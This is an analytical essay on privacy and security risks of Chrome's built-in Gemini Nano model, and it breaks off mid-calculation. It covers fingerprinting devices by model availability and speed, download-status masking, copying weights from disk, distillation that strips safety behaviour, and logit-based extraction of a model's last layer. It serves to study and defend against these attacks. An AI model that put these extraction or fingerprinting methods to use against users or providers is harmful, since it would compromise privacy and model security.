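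Rate limits have a similar weakness. Suppose Chrome allowed each origin ten prompts a minute. On the laptop in Fleshman and Lucas's tests, a script answering other people's prompts would lose about three quarters of its output, while a profiling script could request several labels in one prompt and stay within the limit. The first script could also combine several short questions into one long prompt, so limiting processing time would work better than counting prompts. An advertising network on thousands of sites would get a separate allowance on each. Any limit strict enough to prevent profiling would also break legitimate features, such as a writing assistant that checks each paragraph as the user finishes it. A looser limit on processing time would still make large-scale unpaid computation unprofitable without affecting most legitimate sites.

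Companies have stronger controls over the machines they manage. Fleshman and Lucas tested two Chrome policies that block the model completely. Setting `BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled` to false makes every built-in AI interface report that the model is unavailable. Setting `GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings` to 1 prevents the download and deletes the model if it is already there. Neither policy applies unless an administrator sets it, and both disable useful features, including any internal applications that depend on the model.

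The researchers also want Chrome to report to administrators which sites use the model and how often. A company could then keep the model and still notice if a news site ran it hundreds of times in an afternoon. The report would list the site but not the script on its pages that made the calls.

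## Identifying devices from model availability and speed

A script that can call the model can also learn about the visitor's computer without reading any of their text. DataDome's *How Chrome’s New AI Web APIs Are Enabling Hardware Fingerprinting* (April 2026) describes two ways to do this. A page can check whether the model is available and measure how fast it answers.

DataDome sells bot detection and presents both methods as defences. Bots often claim to be ordinary laptops or phones while running on other hardware, and a site can use the model to check. A company could use the same measurements to recognise people without cookies.

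### What the availability answer depends on

DataDome looked mainly at the Summarizer API, which condenses text and uses the same model as the Prompt API. Its `availability()` method returns the same four values. Setting aside whether the model is already downloaded, the hardware test that Google documents comes down to

able = (graphics memory > 4 GB) or (RAM ≥ 16 GB and cores ≥ 4)

From an "able" answer, the site can't tell which of the two conditions the device meets, but an "unable" answer means it meets neither. A desktop with a weak graphics card and 32 GB of RAM would therefore qualify, although DataDome's looser summary reads as if any one shortfall would disqualify a device.

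The model may also be "unavailable" for reasons other than memory and cores. The computer may have too little free disk space. Google's developer documentation lists a requirement of 22 GB, while its help page, according to Android Authority, lists about 20 GB. An employer may have switched the model off. Chromium's source code also contains a blocklist of graphics processors and drivers that nearly always crash or run very slowly.

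These details matter for DataDome's intended use, which is to catch contradictions. In one example, a browser reports fewer than four processor cores but can run the model, so the core count may be false. A real two-core machine with a good graphics card would look the same, though such machines are rare. In another example, a browser reports that it is running on a recent MacBook with at least 16 GB of memory but cannot run the model. That could be a bot, or a MacBook with a full disk. DataDome recommends only "additional scrutiny" in this case, which seems right.

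The Prompt API adds another threshold, because a page can check separately whether a device supports text, images and audio. DataDome found in Chromium's code that text and images need roughly 3 GB of graphics memory, slightly less than the documented figure, and that audio needs about 6 GB. It therefore divides devices into those that support nothing, those that support text and images, and those that also support audio.

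The middle group is less uniform than DataDome suggests. DataDome assumes that a good enough processor can handle audio without a graphics card, but the code allows this only if Google has enabled a particular feature. According to Google's documentation, audio input requires a graphics processor. If so, the middle group also includes computers with plenty of RAM but very little graphics memory.

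When the API launched, the audio test worked only on computers that had already downloaded the model. Reilly Grant of the Chrome team explained in May 2026, in the thread that Bogadi started, that Chrome cannot determine what a model will support until it has downloaded one. Until then, it returns "downloadable" even for kinds of input that the device will not support. Grant's team was changing the code to give correct answers earlier. That change would help both developers and anyone fingerprinting devices.

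### Timing the answers

Model availability puts a gaming desktop and a modest office laptop in the same group. To separate them, DataDome has the model perform a short counting task through `promptStreaming()` and records the time to first token (the delay before any output arrives) and the throughput (tokens produced per second).

The two numbers reflect different parts of the hardware. Before it can write anything, the model has to process the whole prompt, which it does in parallel, so the delay depends largely on raw computing power. It then writes one token at a time, and for each token the computer must read most of the model's weights from memory. Throughput is therefore limited to roughly

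tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights

A model with 4 GB of weights can generate up to about 12 tokens per second from memory that delivers 50 GB per second, and up to about 100 on a graphics card that delivers 400 GB per second. A script can't read the bandwidth directly, but it can observe how fast the model generates tokens.

The script first runs the model a few times to load the weights, then repeats the measurement. The API returns pieces of text rather than tokens, so DataDome assumes four characters per token and estimates the speed as (C / 4) / T for C characters received in T seconds. The error in the token count hardly matters, because it is the same on every device that gives the same answer. A bigger flaw is that T includes the initial delay. The counting task produces only about 50 characters. On a device that takes half a second to start and another half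 second to write them, the estimate is half the true writing speed. A longer answer would better separate the delay from the writing speed.

DataDome suggests that a detection company could build a table matching ranges of these numbers to families of hardware. It calls the method "highly experimental" and warns that heat, power-saving modes and other programs change a computer's speed. It found the values "relatively stable" in its own measurements, but it published neither the measurements nor the number of devices tested, so the method has no published error rate.

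In the June 2026 discussion of *Intent to Ship: CPU Performance API*, Google engineer Nikos Papaspyrou argued that a web application can use a benchmark to learn how fast a computer is at that moment, but has no reliable way to learn how powerful it is independently of what else it is running. Papaspyrou was arguing for a new feature that would supply this information, not discussing language models, but the objection applies to DataDome's method unless the script can repeat the test on several visits and keep the fastest result.

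Chrome uses the highest-quality model that the device can run, according to *Highest Quality vs Fastest Inference dropdown?* (Steiner and Duvall, 2025), a thread on the mailing list for Chrome's early testers. A computer that barely qualifies for the 4-billion-parameter variant may therefore generate text more slowly than a weaker one running the 2-billion variant. A lookup table would have to account for the variant as well as the speed.

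Since October 2025, Chrome has also been able to run the model on CPUs (Google, 2025). More computers can now run it, so knowing that a computer can do so reveals less about the device, but the range of speeds is wider. The laptop in Fleshman and Lucas's tests took more than twice as long per prompt without its graphics processor.

Making the browser's clock less precise, a common defence against timing attacks, would do little here because the timing differences between devices are tenths of a second or more. To hide them, Chrome would have to delay output on fast computers, and users would lose the benefit of their faster hardware.

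### The entropy of DataDome's traffic shares

In the traffic DataDome observed, 4% of visits came from browsers able to run the Summarizer API and 50% from browsers on devices with insufficient hardware. The other 46% were "undefined", most likely because they came from browsers without the API, such as Firefox and Safari.

Entropy measures how much an answer narrows down who gave it. An answer that a share p of visitors give carries −log₂ p bits, so each bit halves the group of possible visitors. Entropy is the average over all answers:

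H = −Σ p log₂ p = 0.04 × 4.64 + 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.46 × 1.12 ≈ 1.20 bits

About 1.00 of the 1.20 bits comes from whether the interface exists at all, which has nothing to do with the hardware. A site could learn most of that from the browser's name and version, which the browser sends anyway.

Among the 54% of visits from browsers with the interface, 4/54 or 7.4% are able and 92.6% are unable. The entropy of this split is only about 0.38 bits. But the average hides a large difference between the two answers:

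| Answer | Share of browsers with the interface | Information | Group of 1,000 shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable | 92.6% | 0.11 bits | 926 |
| Able | 7.4% | 3.75 bits | 74 |

Model availability reveals far more about the owner of a powerful computer than about the owner of a weak one. Timing the model widens this gap because it works only on devices that can run the model. If a script could sort those devices into eight equally common speed groups (eight is an illustrative number), it would gain another 3 bits about each device, for a total of 6.75 bits, or one browser in 108.

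The percentages should not be taken as shares of people, because many visitors to DataDome's customers' sites are bots, and bots on small servers would increase the "unable" share. The figures also predate the Prompt API's launch on ordinary websites.

### Why combinations matter

A few bits of information are not enough to identify a person, and W3C's *Mitigating Browser Fingerprinting in Web Specifications* (2025) puts the amount needed to single out every person at thirty-some bits. Fingerprinting works by combining many small differences, such as screen size, time zone, language and installed fonts.

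Suppose a site has 100,000 desktop Chrome visitors and already knows 12 bits about each. This leaves groups of about 24 people, on average, who look alike. If availability is independent of the other signals, an "unable" answer reduces a group of 24 to about 23, and an "able" answer reduces it to about two.

In practice the signals overlap. For two signals A and B,

H(A, B) = H(A) + H(B | A)

where H(B | A) is what B adds for someone who already knows A. Many browsers reveal the name of the graphics processor. If that name belongs to an expensive card, the site already knows that the computer can run the model, and the availability answer adds almost nothing.

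That doesn't make the answer harmless. W3C advises designers not to dismiss a new source of information because a similar one exists, partly because similar sources are not identical. For example, a privacy tool might replace the graphics processor's name with a generic one, but the model would still be available and run at the real card's speed. That mismatch could make the visitor stand out. DataDome's bot detection relies on the same effect.

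W3C also asks how long a characteristic lasts, whether every site gets the same value, whether a page can read it without the user's involvement, and whether anyone could notice. Availability is a concern on the first three counts because hardware changes rarely, all sites get the same answer, and `availability()` needs no click. It is less of a concern on the fourth because the browser handles every call and could flag a page that checks for the model but never uses it. A timing test is easier to spot because the page has to run the model several times.

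Browser makers have been more careful with WICG's *CPU Performance API*, a proposal from the W3C group that incubates new web features. It lets a page learn which of four tiers the processor belongs to. Each tier is meant to contain at least 10% of devices, which caps the information at log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In DataDome's data, "able" falls below that 10% minimum, at 4% of all traffic and 7.4% of browsers with the Prompt API. At 7.4%, a page learns less than half a bit more than the cap allows. The main difference between the designs is that the CPU proposal sets a target that browsers can check against real devices, whereas the Prompt API's groups are a side effect of Gemini Nano's requirements.

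Even the 10% rule protects visitors less than it appears to. Rooney's *Chrome has a new potential fingerprint vector* examines how Chrome assigns the tiers. Chrome bases them mainly on the number of cores, with a few exceptions for particular processors. An eight-core computer in the top tier is therefore very likely to have an Apple M-series or Intel Core Ultra chip, which neither the core count nor the tier would show alone. Rooney works for Zyte, a web-scraping company whose customers have reason to avoid detection by firms like DataDome. Zyte and DataDome nevertheless agree that the most revealing test is whether all the values are consistent with one another.

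### The 6.6 bits in the specification

The draft *Writing Assistance APIs*, which covers the Summarizer API, addresses fingerprinting in a privacy section several pages long. Most of the section is about whether the user has already downloaded a model.

If one model serves every feature, its download status has four possible values and carries at most two bits. A browser could instead download a separate fine-tuning (a small set of extra weights) for each kind of summary, and the Summarizer API offers four types, two formats and three lengths. According to the draft, the status of those fine-tunings would provide about 6.6 bits.

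The draft doesn't show the calculation, but the figure matches

log₂(4 × 2 × 3 × 4) = log₂ 96 ≈ 6.58

which is 24 kinds of summary times four statuses. It assumes that all 96 combinations are equally likely, and that a site learns one of them. But the site itself chooses which kind of summary to ask about, so the choice tells it nothing about the visitor. One query reveals one status, or at most two bits. A site can make all 24 queries, though, and if the statuses were independent and evenly spread it could learn up to 24 × 2 = 48 bits, more than enough to identify anyone.

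Real browsers would yield far fewer than 48 bits. Few fine-tunings would be downloading at any moment, and most people would have only the common ones. If each had a 5% chance of being on a user's disk, independently of the others, the total would be 24 × 0.29, or about 6.9 bits. This is close to the draft's figure only by coincidence.

Chrome is much closer to the two-bit case because it uses one base model, and Google mentions extra weights for only some of the APIs, such as the proofreading API.

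### Masking the download status

The draft's first defence is to hide whether the model is already on the device. When a page calls `availability()`, the browser may return "downloadable" even if the true status is "downloading" or "available". The draft suggests masking the status by default, separately for each site and each set of options. Once the site has successfully called `create()`, it gets the true status. If the user clears the site's data, the browser must start masking again.

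| True status | Masked answer |
|---|---|
| Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Downloadable | Downloadable |
| Downloading | Downloadable |
| Available | Downloadable |

Masking reduces the four answers to two, which match the two groups in DataDome's study. DataDome counted "downloadable" and "available" together because both mean that the hardware is good enough, so its availability test still works under masking. Masking hides what the user or the browser has done, but not what kind of computer they have.

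A browser could also hide the hardware by returning "downloadable" on every computer. Sites opened on weak machines would then offer features that fail at the next step, and developers could no longer use the method for its main purpose, deciding in advance whether to use a cloud model.

Masking is also optional, and Chrome may not do it here. Under the suggested scheme, a new site would always get "downloadable" at first, even if the model were already on the disk, but Google's *Writer API* tells developers to call `availability()` to find out whether the model is ready.

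However, the status matters less than it used to. According to the same page, Chrome downloads Gemini Nano the first time any website uses a built-in AI feature, so the model's presence once showed that the user had visited such a site. Chrome now also downloads the model without a site triggering it, so its presence shows little more than that the computer can run it.

### Friction, cancelling and eviction

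Masking would be useless if a page could get the same information from `create()`, so the draft makes that method harder to abuse. Starting a download requires user activation, and the browser may ask for the user's consent. Calling `create()` to check whether the model is missing also changes the result of later checks, because the browser downloads the missing model, which is then present for every site.

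Under the draft's procedure, `create()` requires a click only if the model is not already on the disk. Before any click, the call therefore succeeds if the model is present and fails if it is missing, and a failed call changes nothing on the disk. A page can use the result to learn the status that masking was supposed to hide. Requiring a click in both cases would prevent this.

The evidence stays spoiled only if a page can't restore the earlier state. The draft therefore recommends that browsers never let a page cancel a download. If a page requests cancellation, it receives an error as if the download had stopped, but the browser should keep the data it has already downloaded and at most pause. The same applies if the page sends the user to another address, because a script can do that too. Users may still cancel a download themselves. Chrome appears to follow this rule, since closing the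 tab does not stop the download.

A page must not be able to make the browser delete a model either. In the draft's example, a browser supports 100 translation pairs but keeps only the 30 used most recently. A page could request 30 new pairs, push out all the old ones, and so reset the evidence at any time. A browser can prevent this by refusing new downloads when space is short instead of deleting existing models.

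Chrome deletes the model when disk space runs low, and Google's documentation lists no exception for space used by websites. Browsers let sites store large amounts of data, so a page might be able to trigger the deletion by filling the disk. This would be slow and conspicuous, and it would change only one bit of information, whether the model is available. The model would come back only after a page called `create()` again.

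Most of these rules are recommendations, because the draft leaves browsers free to protect privacy by other means. The simplest alternative is to give each site its own copy of the model, as browsers already do with most stored data, so that no site could learn anything from another site's copy. With a 4 GB model, a user who visited ten such sites would have to download and store 40 GB. A browser could save the disk space by reusing the stored copy and repeating only the download, but this would still use the same bandwidth. Neither option would hide the user's hardware from sites.

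### Languages and faked downloads

Some downloads reveal information about the user as well as the device's history. Browsers with a translation feature may fetch a separate file for each pair of languages, and having the file for a minority language could suggest where someone comes from or which community they belong to. The file would also be highly distinctive. If one user in 10,000 had it, a site that detected it would gain about 13 bits (log₂ 10,000) of identifying information.

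In such cases, the draft permits a browser that already has the file to fake a download by waiting a few seconds and reporting progress. If a download finishes in two or three seconds, the site can't tell whether the user already had the file or has a fast connection. The draft describes this as plausible deniability and doesn't count it as protection against fingerprinting.

A determined site could often detect a faked download. A real download uses bandwidth, so the site can fetch something else at the same time and check whether the connection slows down. The browser must also decide how long the faked download should take. If it repeats the time the real download took, the first site could deliberately slow that download to encode information in the delay, which every later site could read. The draft recognises both problems and recommends combining faked downloads with other measures,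 such as asking the user.

The Prompt API also lets a page list the languages it expects. Cáceres reported that TAG members saw a risk in letting sites choose these languages freely, because a site could probe one after another. They tentatively thought that a local model needs only the languages the user understands, and perhaps the page's own, and that the browser could download these together with the model. A site could still test for other languages by changing the language of its pages on each visit, but that would be much easier to notice. The danger in Chrome is small for now, since Google's launch announcement listed only English, Spanish and Japanese for the Prompt API. The minority-language problem therefore mainly concerns translation.

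### Recognising the model by its answers

Two computers with identical hardware may have different versions of the model. The draft withholds the version number from pages, as well as the download size, which could reveal the version. Pages receive only the fraction of the model downloaded so far.

Neither measure stops a page from prompting the model. Different versions answer some prompts differently, so a script can send a set of prompts and compare the answers with those recorded from each version. The draft and the TAG both acknowledge this, but neither gives measurements of how well the method works.

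Because the answers are partly random, the script usually has to send a question more than once. If one version answers yes 80% of the time and another 50% of the time, about 25 repetitions would distinguish them with an error rate near 5%. At the 1.4 seconds per prompt that Fleshman and Lucas measured, that would take 35 seconds. A question on which the versions' answers nearly always differ would need only one or two prompts.

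The draft's remedy is to tie the model's version to the browser's. If every copy of Chrome 150 had the same model, a site that recognised the model would learn only that the browser was Chrome 150, which the browser already discloses. In the notation above, where V is the model's version and B is the browser's, the aim is H(V | B) = 0.

Chrome updates the model separately from the browser. It checks for a new model when the browser starts and keeps using the old one while the new one downloads. If 10% of users on one browser version still had the old model, a site that could recognise it would gain 3.3 bits of identifying information about each of them and 0.15 bits about each of the others. This information would be out of date once a user's model updated, so it could link two visits on the same day but probably not two visits months apart.

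Stricter rules also have a drawback. If a browser refused to run an old model, it would have to report the model as missing after each update, and sites could watch the status change. The draft suggests letting the old model keep working until it is replaced, even though its users would be briefly recognisable. Where the operating system supplies the model, the browser may be unable to choose either approach.

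Tying the versions together also doesn't hide which variant Chrome chose to suit the machine. Detecting the 4-billion-parameter variant reveals that the device did well in Chrome's graphics test, and a script can combine this with the measured speed.

### Two sites watching one download

In its November 2025 comments, the TAG described an attack that needs two cooperating sites. Since all sites share the model, two pages open in the same browser can both watch the same download. If their owners compare the progress each page recorded and find that it matches, they know they have the same visitor, even though the browser gives them no common identifier. W3C calls this general technique transient event correlation.

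The draft contains a partial defence. Each page sees progress only on what remained when it began to watch. If a fraction s had already arrived when the second page joined, and the first page now sees the fraction f, the second sees

g = (f − s) / (1 − s)

When the second page joins at 90%, its figure starts from zero while the first page shows 90%. But s is constant, so the two figures rise together, pause together if the connection fails, and reach 100% at the same moment. The two owners can therefore compare finishing times instead of percentages.

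If 100,000 visitors to the two sites download the model on the same day, at evenly spread times, about 1.2 downloads finish every second. On average, only about 0.23 other downloads would finish by chance within a tenth of a second of any given one, so a match would usually be correct.

The opportunity is rare, though, because both pages must be open while the model downloads. A 5 GiB download takes about 36 minutes at 20 megabits per second, and most users download each version only once. The sites can also usually link the visits more easily through the shared IP address. W3C considers such correlation a concern mainly when the IP address can't link the visits, for example because two tabs use different network connections. Sites can create similar signals by loading the processor heavily enough for another page to detect, and a shared model may leak information about other pages' prompts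 in the same way.

The TAG would prefer that pages be unable to check whether a browser-wide model exists or watch it download. The browser would request permission and show the progress itself. It could also run the prompt on a server when the computer was too weak, and Cáceres suggested completely obscuring whether the model is on the device. The groups behind DataDome's 4% and 50% figures would then return the same availability result, but their speeds would still differ. Sites would also be unable to tell users of weaker computers that their text was being sent to a server.

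## Copying the model from its files or from its answers

Copying the model takes either the file that holds its weights or a large number of its answers, far more than the few needed to identify a device. An attacker who has the weights can run the model without limits, inspect its internal scores or train it further. With only the answers, the attacker has to train another model to imitate it.

A computer's owner can copy the model from its files or from its answers, but a web page can only try to copy it from its answers. The page cannot read the visitor's disk, and the Prompt API gives it only text.

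### The file on the user's disk

According to Chromium's guidelines for its own engineers, Chrome can't stop its users from seeing a model's weights or predictions, because doing so is "not feasible on the client devices where Chrome runs". The processor needs the weights in readable form to compute an answer, and the computer's owner controls the processor and the memory. Anyone who runs the model file in their own software can also see its predictions by printing the score the model gives to every possible next word.

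Several copies of Gemini Nano are public on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Gemini-Nano*, posted by the user oongaboongahacker, contains a 1.78 GB `weights.bin` file. *Gemini Nano Safetensors* contains the weights from a June 2024 test build of Chrome, converted to a format that more programs can read. The conversion took about seven hours and 20 minutes on a machine with 32 GB of memory. *Gemini Nano from Chrome Canary 128.0.6557.0* adapts that copy for other AI software, and its uploader did not know what licence applied. Another copy, *gemini nano extracted from chrome*, runs in Google's MediaPipe toolkit. Its uploader first thought it was a base model, which has no training to follow instructions, but then noticed that it seemed to have had some of that training.

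The two copies with a stated version are of Nano 2, and Chrome has since moved to Nano 3. Chrome keeps the newer file in an ordinary folder, so it is no better hidden than the older one. Fleshman and Lucas found that Chrome does not tie the installed model to one browser profile. According to Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*, the company also offers developers the engine that runs Nano in Chrome, so someone with the file may not need to write much software to use it.

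A copy goes out of date when Google updates the model. Each update replaces the whole model, partly because the weights can change so much between versions. But the computer the first copy came from will normally receive the next version too.

Google may not lose much from such copying. It has not published Nano's weights, as the blog post *You can finally use the new Prompt API* points out, but it gives away a closely related model, Gemma 3n. *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?*, a post on the mailing list for Chrome's early testers, quotes Google's statement that Gemma 3n shares its architecture with the next generation of Nano. The two models' weights may still differ, but anyone who just wants a capable small model can download Gemma and avoid the question of the licence.

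The shared design may also make copying slightly easier. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* describes a model with 4 billion effective parameters that contains a working model with 2 billion, and links this design to Nano 3. If Chrome's two variants are nested the same way, anyone who copies the larger one also gets the smaller.

### Encryption and protected memory

Encrypting the file would stop people from simply copying it to another machine, but the browser would have to decrypt the weights to use them. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of mobile apps in which most apps left their models unprotected. The rest encrypted only the files, so an attacker could still take the decrypted weights from memory.

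Protected hardware can prevent even an attacker who has taken over the operating system from reading the weights. TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors, divides a phone into a normal part, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure part whose memory the normal part can't read. The weights stay hidden if the phone decrypts and runs the model only in the secure part.

The main difficulty is speed. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 GB of secure memory, and reserving that much permanently would leave too little for other apps. Setting up the model and its secure memory on demand delayed the first word by 11.6 seconds on the development board that Wang and colleagues used. Processing a 512-token prompt without the board's AI accelerator took a further 164 seconds.

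The system loads the weights in the order the calculation uses them, so the first layers can run while later ones are still loading. It also lets the secure part use the accelerator through a small driver of about 1,000 lines, compared with more than 60,000 for the ordinary one. A short driver matters because a bug in the secure part could expose the weights. The first word arrived 5.2% to 28.3% later on average than in an unprotected version with the same loading method, and the model wrote 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. These delays seem small enough for a commercial product.

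Wang and colleagues do not consider side channels or physical attacks on the memory chips, so a device owner with laboratory equipment might still copy the model. Designs with less overhead protect only part of the model and disguise the weights they process outside the secure area. Attackers can defeat some of these disguises using publicly available models, which would be a particular concern for Nano because it is similar to Gemma 3n.

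Chrome could not easily adopt full protection on its own, because it runs as an ordinary program on many kinds of desktop hardware, and TrustZone needs support from the operating system and the device's maker. Phones are a better prospect. Google said in Bogadi's announcement that it was prototyping an Android version of the Prompt API that uses the operating system's own model. A phone maker could keep that model's weights in protected memory, but apps and websites would still receive its answers.

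### Models that sites send to their visitors

When a site supplies its own model, the site risks having a visitor copy it. According to WeAreDevelopers' *Prompt API & WebNN*, the WebLLM library keeps such a model in the browser's cache, where visitors can save the files. They can also record the download. Either way, one visit is enough to get an exact copy. Encryption helps even less here than in Chrome, because the page has to give the browser the key, and visitors can read everything the page sends.

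Often the model is already public, so there is nothing to steal. *Gemma 4 E2B-it WebGPU W4*, for example, is a version of one of Google's open models that runs in web pages and leaves out the image and audio weights. Google publishes the original under the Apache licence, which lets anyone copy and modify it.

A site takes a real risk when it has trained the model further on its own material. Suppose a legal publisher adapts an open model using thousands of contracts annotated by its lawyers. A competitor who visits the site can copy the adapted model and might recover some of the contracts from its weights. If the publisher stores its changes as a small set of extra weights, as Google does for its proofreading feature, those weights are the most valuable part of the model and the quickest to download.

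Chromium's guidelines on models supplied by sites are meant to protect the browser from a malicious model and do nothing to protect the model from visitors. The publisher's only dependable technical protection is to keep the model on a server, so that competitors would have to copy it from its answers.

### Training an imitation on answers

In distillation, an attacker sends prompts q₁ to q_B to one model, records the answers r₁ to r_B, and trains a second model on the pairs. Researchers call the first model the victim and the second the surrogate. The simplest method adjusts the surrogate S to make the victim's answers as probable as possible, which means maximising

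Σ log S(rᵢ | qᵢ)

over all B pairs. The attacker doesn't need to know how the victim works, and the surrogate can have a different size and design.

A text answer shows only the option the victim selected. Some services also return scores for the alternatives, and *Caliber* (2026) examines distillation from those scores. Suppose the victim gives "positive" a probability of 51% and "neutral" 48% for a restaurant review. The text answer is just "positive", but the scores show that the two labels were nearly tied. A surrogate can learn this from one scored answer, but it would need text answers from many repetitions of the same query.

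An imitation may also lack some of the victim model's safety behaviour. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that a surrogate trained only on harmless medical questions and answers lost much of its safety behaviour. Refusals probably don't transfer well if the attacker never asks anything the victim would refuse.

### What output scores reveal about the weights

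An attacker with access to the model's scores can recover some of its actual weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial models from OpenAI in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*.

Before choosing a token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of d numbers, the hidden state h. Its last layer is a matrix W with d columns and one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives a score for every token:

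z = Wh

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. Llama models, for instance, had hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

The attacker sends n different prompts and puts the resulting score vectors side by side in a matrix Z. If H contains the corresponding hidden states, then

Z = WH, and so rank(Z) ≤ d

The rank is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. Suppose a toy model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens. Each answer comes with a vector of five scores, which is a mixture of the same two columns of W. Once the attacker has two independent score vectors, any third is a combination of them, so the rank stays at two. With a real model, the attacker collects more than d vectors, and the rank stops growing at d, the model's hidden size.

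Rounding errors blur this slightly, so Carlini and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, Z = UΣVᵀ, which sorts the directions in the data by how much they contribute. The contributions fall sharply after about d directions. For five of six open models, the method's estimate of the hidden size was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of the official 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

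The same decomposition reveals the last layer. The first d columns of UΣ equal WG, where G is an unknown invertible d × d matrix. The attacker can't remove G using the scores alone, because

(WG)(G⁻¹h) = Wh

A model with last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹h would give the same scores as the original, so the attacker knows the last layer only up to a linear transformation. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

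OpenAI's interface did not return all the scores, but it reported log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let callers add a bias B to the score of any token they named. A log-probability y is the score minus a constant that is the same for every token in that answer. If a large bias pushes token i into the top five beside a reference token R, the constant cancels:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

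Repeating this across the vocabulary gives all the scores relative to R. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in total, and learned the hidden size of a GPT-3.5 model for about $200. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

Later work has strengthened parts of this result. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) shows that output probabilities are enough to recover the hidden state up to a linear transformation, so a service gains no protection by returning probabilities instead of raw scores. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) describes an attack that needs only the chosen tokens. Computers store large numbers less precisely than small ones, so adding a bias rounds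 the scores differently depending on their size. An attacker who controls the bias can use this rounding to recover the original scores, including the constant that earlier methods could not determine.

### Why the Prompt API does not allow this

These attacks require scores, probabilities or control over a bias, and the Prompt API offers none of them. In the draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, `prompt()` returns only a string. A page can use a response constraint to rule words out, but it can't make a word slightly more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues suggested, as a defence, replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which works much like a response constraint.

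A script could still estimate scores from how often the model chooses each word. Suppose a constraint allows only words A and B, each a single token, and the model chooses A with probability p. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = (z_A − z_B) / τ

where τ is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice is. In the best case, with p near one half, n answers give the left-hand side with a standard error of 2/√n. An error of 0.01 takes 40,000 answers. Finding a hidden size of 2,048 requires more than 2,048 prompts with more than 2,048 scores each, or at least 4.2 million such estimates. At 1.4 seconds per answer, the speed of the laptop in Fleshman and Lucas's tests, the attack would take over 7,000 years. Errors of 0.01 might still be too large to show where the singular values drop.

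Google withheld two sampling settings from ordinary web pages, temperature and top-k. Top-k limits the choice to the k most likely tokens. Carlini and colleagues warned that free control over both settings could leak scores. If token A's score is 8 higher than token B's and the temperature is 1, B appears about once in 3,000 answers. Doubling the temperature raises this to about once in 56, and the script then needs roughly one-thirteenth as many answers for the same precision. The attack would still take centuries.

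Omitting the parameters therefore makes the attack harder, but only the lack of scores rules it out. In Bogadi's announcement, Google attributes the omission to concerns about compatibility between browsers, not security, and says that the parameters may return. Google already offers them to websites in a separate trial that began with Chrome 148. If Google added log-probabilities or a token bias, which developers might well want for classification, the last layer would be exposed to any page. This would hardly matter for Nano, because an attacker can read the hidden size and every layer from the file.

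### How well text-only extraction works

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of training a surrogate from text alone. The victim was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the surrogate was one with 8 billion, and each method could use 1,000 queries. The table gives the surrogate's average accuracy on six benchmarks and its fidelity, which measures how closely its answers resemble the victim's, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones.

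| Method | How it trains the surrogate | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | Learns to prefer the victim's answers to its own | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| SeqKD | Copies the victim's answers directly | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| Model Leeching | Keeps only the final answer from each response | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Expands a few starting questions with follow-ups | 59.1% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Repeatedly compares its attempts with the victim's answers | 57.4% | 0.289 |
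| GAD | Trains against a second model that tries to tell the two apart | 55.8% | 0.148 |

Simple copying did as well as the more elaborate methods. Model Leeching was as accurate as simple copying, but its answers looked nothing like the victim model's, so a surrogate can solve the same problems as the victim without closely imitating it. None of the methods came close to reproducing the victim's wording.

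The accuracy figures probably overstate how much the surrogates learned, because the 8-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned before the experiment and could presumably already answer many of the questions.

More queries did not reliably produce a better copy. Liu and colleagues tested four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. SeqKD's accuracy stayed about the same and SODA's rose slightly, while Model Leeching and QEDKS got worse. At 10,000 queries, SeqKD and SODA also lost much of their fidelity, and their output became repetitive. So an attacker who can get millions of answers from visitors' devices might not end up with a better copy, at least with these methods.

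An attacker would gain less by distilling Nano than by distilling the victim model in this experiment, because distillation is most useful when the victim is much stronger than any model the attacker can get. Free models already match or exceed Nano in size.

### Defences that need a provider

Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences, including three that look for suspicious patterns in the queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats extraction as a traffic-monitoring problem, because each query looks plausible by itself and the attack becomes apparent only across many queries. For a built-in model, only the browser could do this monitoring, and an attacker on their own computer could modify the browser or run the model file without it.

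Even providers can't rely on this kind of detection. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two of the detectors recognised QEDKS, which asks distinctive follow-up questions, but SeqKD's queries looked much like ordinary use. *Caliber* also treats extraction and heavy legitimate use as too similar to separate reliably. It proposes degrading the scores sent to suspicious accounts by a controlled amount.

Other defences change the text of the answers, either to make them worse training material or to leave a hidden mark in any surrogate trained on them. A browser could in principle apply these defences on the device. In the tests, their effect depended heavily on the attack, and the marks often did not survive training. Attackers can also try to remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training on them, though this makes the surrogate worse. With one marking method, translating the answers into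 French and back reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6% and its fidelity from 0.377 to 0.088.

### A thousand visits or one laptop

Suppose a site wants to distil Nano with its visitors' computers. At 1.4 seconds per prompt, a visit of one minute yields

60 / 1.4 ≈ 43 answers

A thousand such visits yield about 43,000. The site's owner could produce the same number on one similar laptop in

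43,000 × 1.4 s ≈ 60,000 s

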